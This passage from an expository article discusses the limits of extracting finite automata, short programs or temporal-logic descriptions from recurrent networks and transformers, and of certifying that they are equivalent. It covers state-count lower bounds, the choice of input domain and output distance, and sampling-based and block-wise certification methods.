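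Local regions also cover very little of the input space. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image can move up or down by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the region contains about 10^−1332 of all possible images. Most images outside the region are meaningless noise, but so many are recognisable that the proof does not cover a new photograph of the same object.

### Too many states to read

An exact automaton can be too large even when equivalence is easy to prove. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020) sets out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, the automaton needs separate states for two histories whenever some continuation is accepted after one and rejected after the other.

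A recurrent network with 20 neurons can read a stream of bits and always output the 20th most recent one by passing the bits along like a queue. If two histories differ in the fifth most recent bit, the correct outputs will differ 15 symbols later, when that bit is the 20th most recent. The same reasoning applies to each of the last 20 bits, so an equivalent deterministic state machine needs a separate state for each of their 2^20 (1,048,576) possible settings.

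A smaller automaton must make mistakes. For any given continuation, an automaton with 1,000 states can produce at most 1,000 different series of 20 outputs, but there are 1,048,576 possible correct series. On random bits, it therefore gets the whole series right at most 0.1% of the time. Its state can hold only about 10 bits of information, but it needs 20, so a standard result on lossy compression implies that at least 11% of its outputs are wrong in the long run. These limits apply to any automaton with 1,000 states, whatever method is used to extract it.

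The gap can be far larger for transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues designed transformers that accept a text only if it lists every value of a binary counter in order, from all 0s to all 1s. With four bits, for example, the text lists 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on to 1111, with a marker after each number. At each marker, the transformer attends to the previous marker and checks that the number has increased by one.

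In the full construction, these short numbers are addresses for the digits of a much longer counter. Attention compares each digit with the one at the same address in the previous entry, so the transformer doesn't need to store the count. With n-bit addresses, the long counter has 2^n digits, and running it takes at least 2^(2^n) steps. If an automaton accepts any text at all, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, so an automaton that matches this transformer needs more than 2^(2^n) states. For n = 10, that is over 10^308 states, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

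Copying the transformer into a recurrent network first, as some extraction methods do, doesn't solve the problem in general, because the smallest equivalent recurrent network can be exponentially larger than the transformer. The transformers in this result are specially designed, and Bergsträßer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed on whether training can produce such compact solutions.

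### When a short program is enough

The million-state automaton can be described in one line as "report the 20th most recent bit", and a program can store the bits in 20 variables without listing every combination. The counter also has a short description. A person can understand "each number is one more than the last" without seeing all 10^308 states.

In a sense, any network's weights and update rule are already a short program. A recurrent network with 100 neurons has about 10,000 weights, or 320,000 bits at 32 bits each, which is tiny compared with its 2^3200 possible states. It is harder to find a short program that people can read. We are most likely to find one when the state splits into a few variables with simple update rules.

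An interpretable model cannot be both short and exactly equivalent to a network whose behaviour has no pattern. If a network has memorised arbitrary yes-or-no answers to a million questions, an exact description typically needs about a million bits in any language, or roughly 125,000 characters of ordinary text. Networks cannot compress arbitrary behaviour either. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) shows that the number of neurons a simple recurrent network needs to reproduce an arbitrary deterministic automaton grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of symbols. The huge automata that small networks can match are therefore exceptions with a lot of structure.

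Temporal logic is another alternative to a list of states. Its formulas describe the order of events, for example "every b comes directly after an a". *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that one type of transformer has exactly the same expressive power as a small temporal logic whose only operator for time means "at some earlier position". This logic can describe exactly the languages that have an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it. The odd/even machine keeps returning to both of its states, so no transformer of this type can compute parity for texts of every length. This fits small transformers' poor results on parity in extraction experiments.

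But shorter descriptions are harder to check. Comparing two deterministic automata takes time polynomial in their number of states. Bergsträßer and colleagues studied B-RASP, a small programming language for describing what attention looks for. B-RASP programs can be as compact as the counter transformers, but deciding whether one accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete. Someone who replaces a huge automaton with a short program can read the program, but may have no practical way to prove that it matches the network.

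### Which inputs and which differences matter?

All these methods require a defined input domain. Defining one is easy for a collision-avoidance network, which has five measured inputs with physical limits. For an image classifier, the simplest choice is every possible setting of the pixels, but nearly all of these look like static. Suppose an extracted model stays within 0.1 of the predictor on every real photograph but differs by 30 on one pattern of static. A perfect verifier would report an ε of 30, which is correct but doesn't measure how the model behaves on photographs.

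Excluding the static requires a precise definition of a photograph, and people train image networks partly because nobody can write down such definitions. A second network could decide which images count, but then the guarantee depends on that network being right. Excluding unusual inputs can also be a mistake if an attacker can choose the inputs, because the attacker might supply the worst case on purpose.

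Checking equivalence only in small regions around real inputs avoids the need to define the whole domain, but it assumes that small numerical changes are also small changes in meaning. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, although people would hardly notice. Adding "not" to a text can reverse its meaning.

Teuber and colleagues require agreement only on inputs where the predictor is confident, so the predictor's own confidence determines which inputs are checked. Those inputs can include static, because a network can be confident about that too. Their method for tracking differences also saved less time as they raised the required confidence towards 100%.

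The choice of distance between outputs can also determine the result. Suppose a predictor generates strings of 20 random bits, while the extracted model generates only the strings that end in 1, all equally often.

- **Largest difference on any one string.** The predictor gives each string a probability of about one in a million. The model gives half of them twice that and the other half zero, so the largest difference is about 0.000001.
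- **Sum of the differences over all strings.** This is 1, half of the largest possible value.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence.** This measure from information theory is infinite when measured from the predictor to the model, because the model gives zero probability to strings that the predictor produces.

Agarwal and colleagues choose the sum because it covers all texts and stays finite. They propose a test that takes sampled texts from a language model and checks whether their distribution is close to that of a known weighted automaton. The test doesn't need access to the weights, but the number of samples grows with the number of possible texts k roughly as

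√k/ε² + (k/log k)·log(1/δ)

where ε is the tolerance and δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer. For a vocabulary of 50,000, even texts of up to three tokens would require trillions of samples. Their theorem also promises to accept every distance below ε and reject every distance above it, which no finite sample can do when the distance is very close to ε. The standard test that they rely on leaves a gap between ε/3 and ε, where either answer is allowed.

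A guarantee based on sampling requires choosing a distribution of inputs instead of a domain. The questions people ask a language model can change from month to month, so the guarantee may stop applying.

For larger language models, a "certified" match can be much weaker than formal equivalence. In *BlockCert* (2025), Andric examined models with up to 3 billion parameters, block by block. A block passes if its replacement closely reproduces the original's output on most tokens (typically at least 94%) in a set of prompts and has little effect on the model's prediction errors. One test of GPT-2 small used two prompts. The replacements are copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so they are no simpler, and the small errors come from differences in how two programs do the arithmetic.

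Andric also provides a computer-checked theorem that turns limits on each block's error into a limit on the whole model's error. The theorem requires the block limits to hold for every input, but the certificates contain errors measured on the chosen prompts. Andric states that the certificates are evidence about those prompts and not a guarantee for all future inputs.
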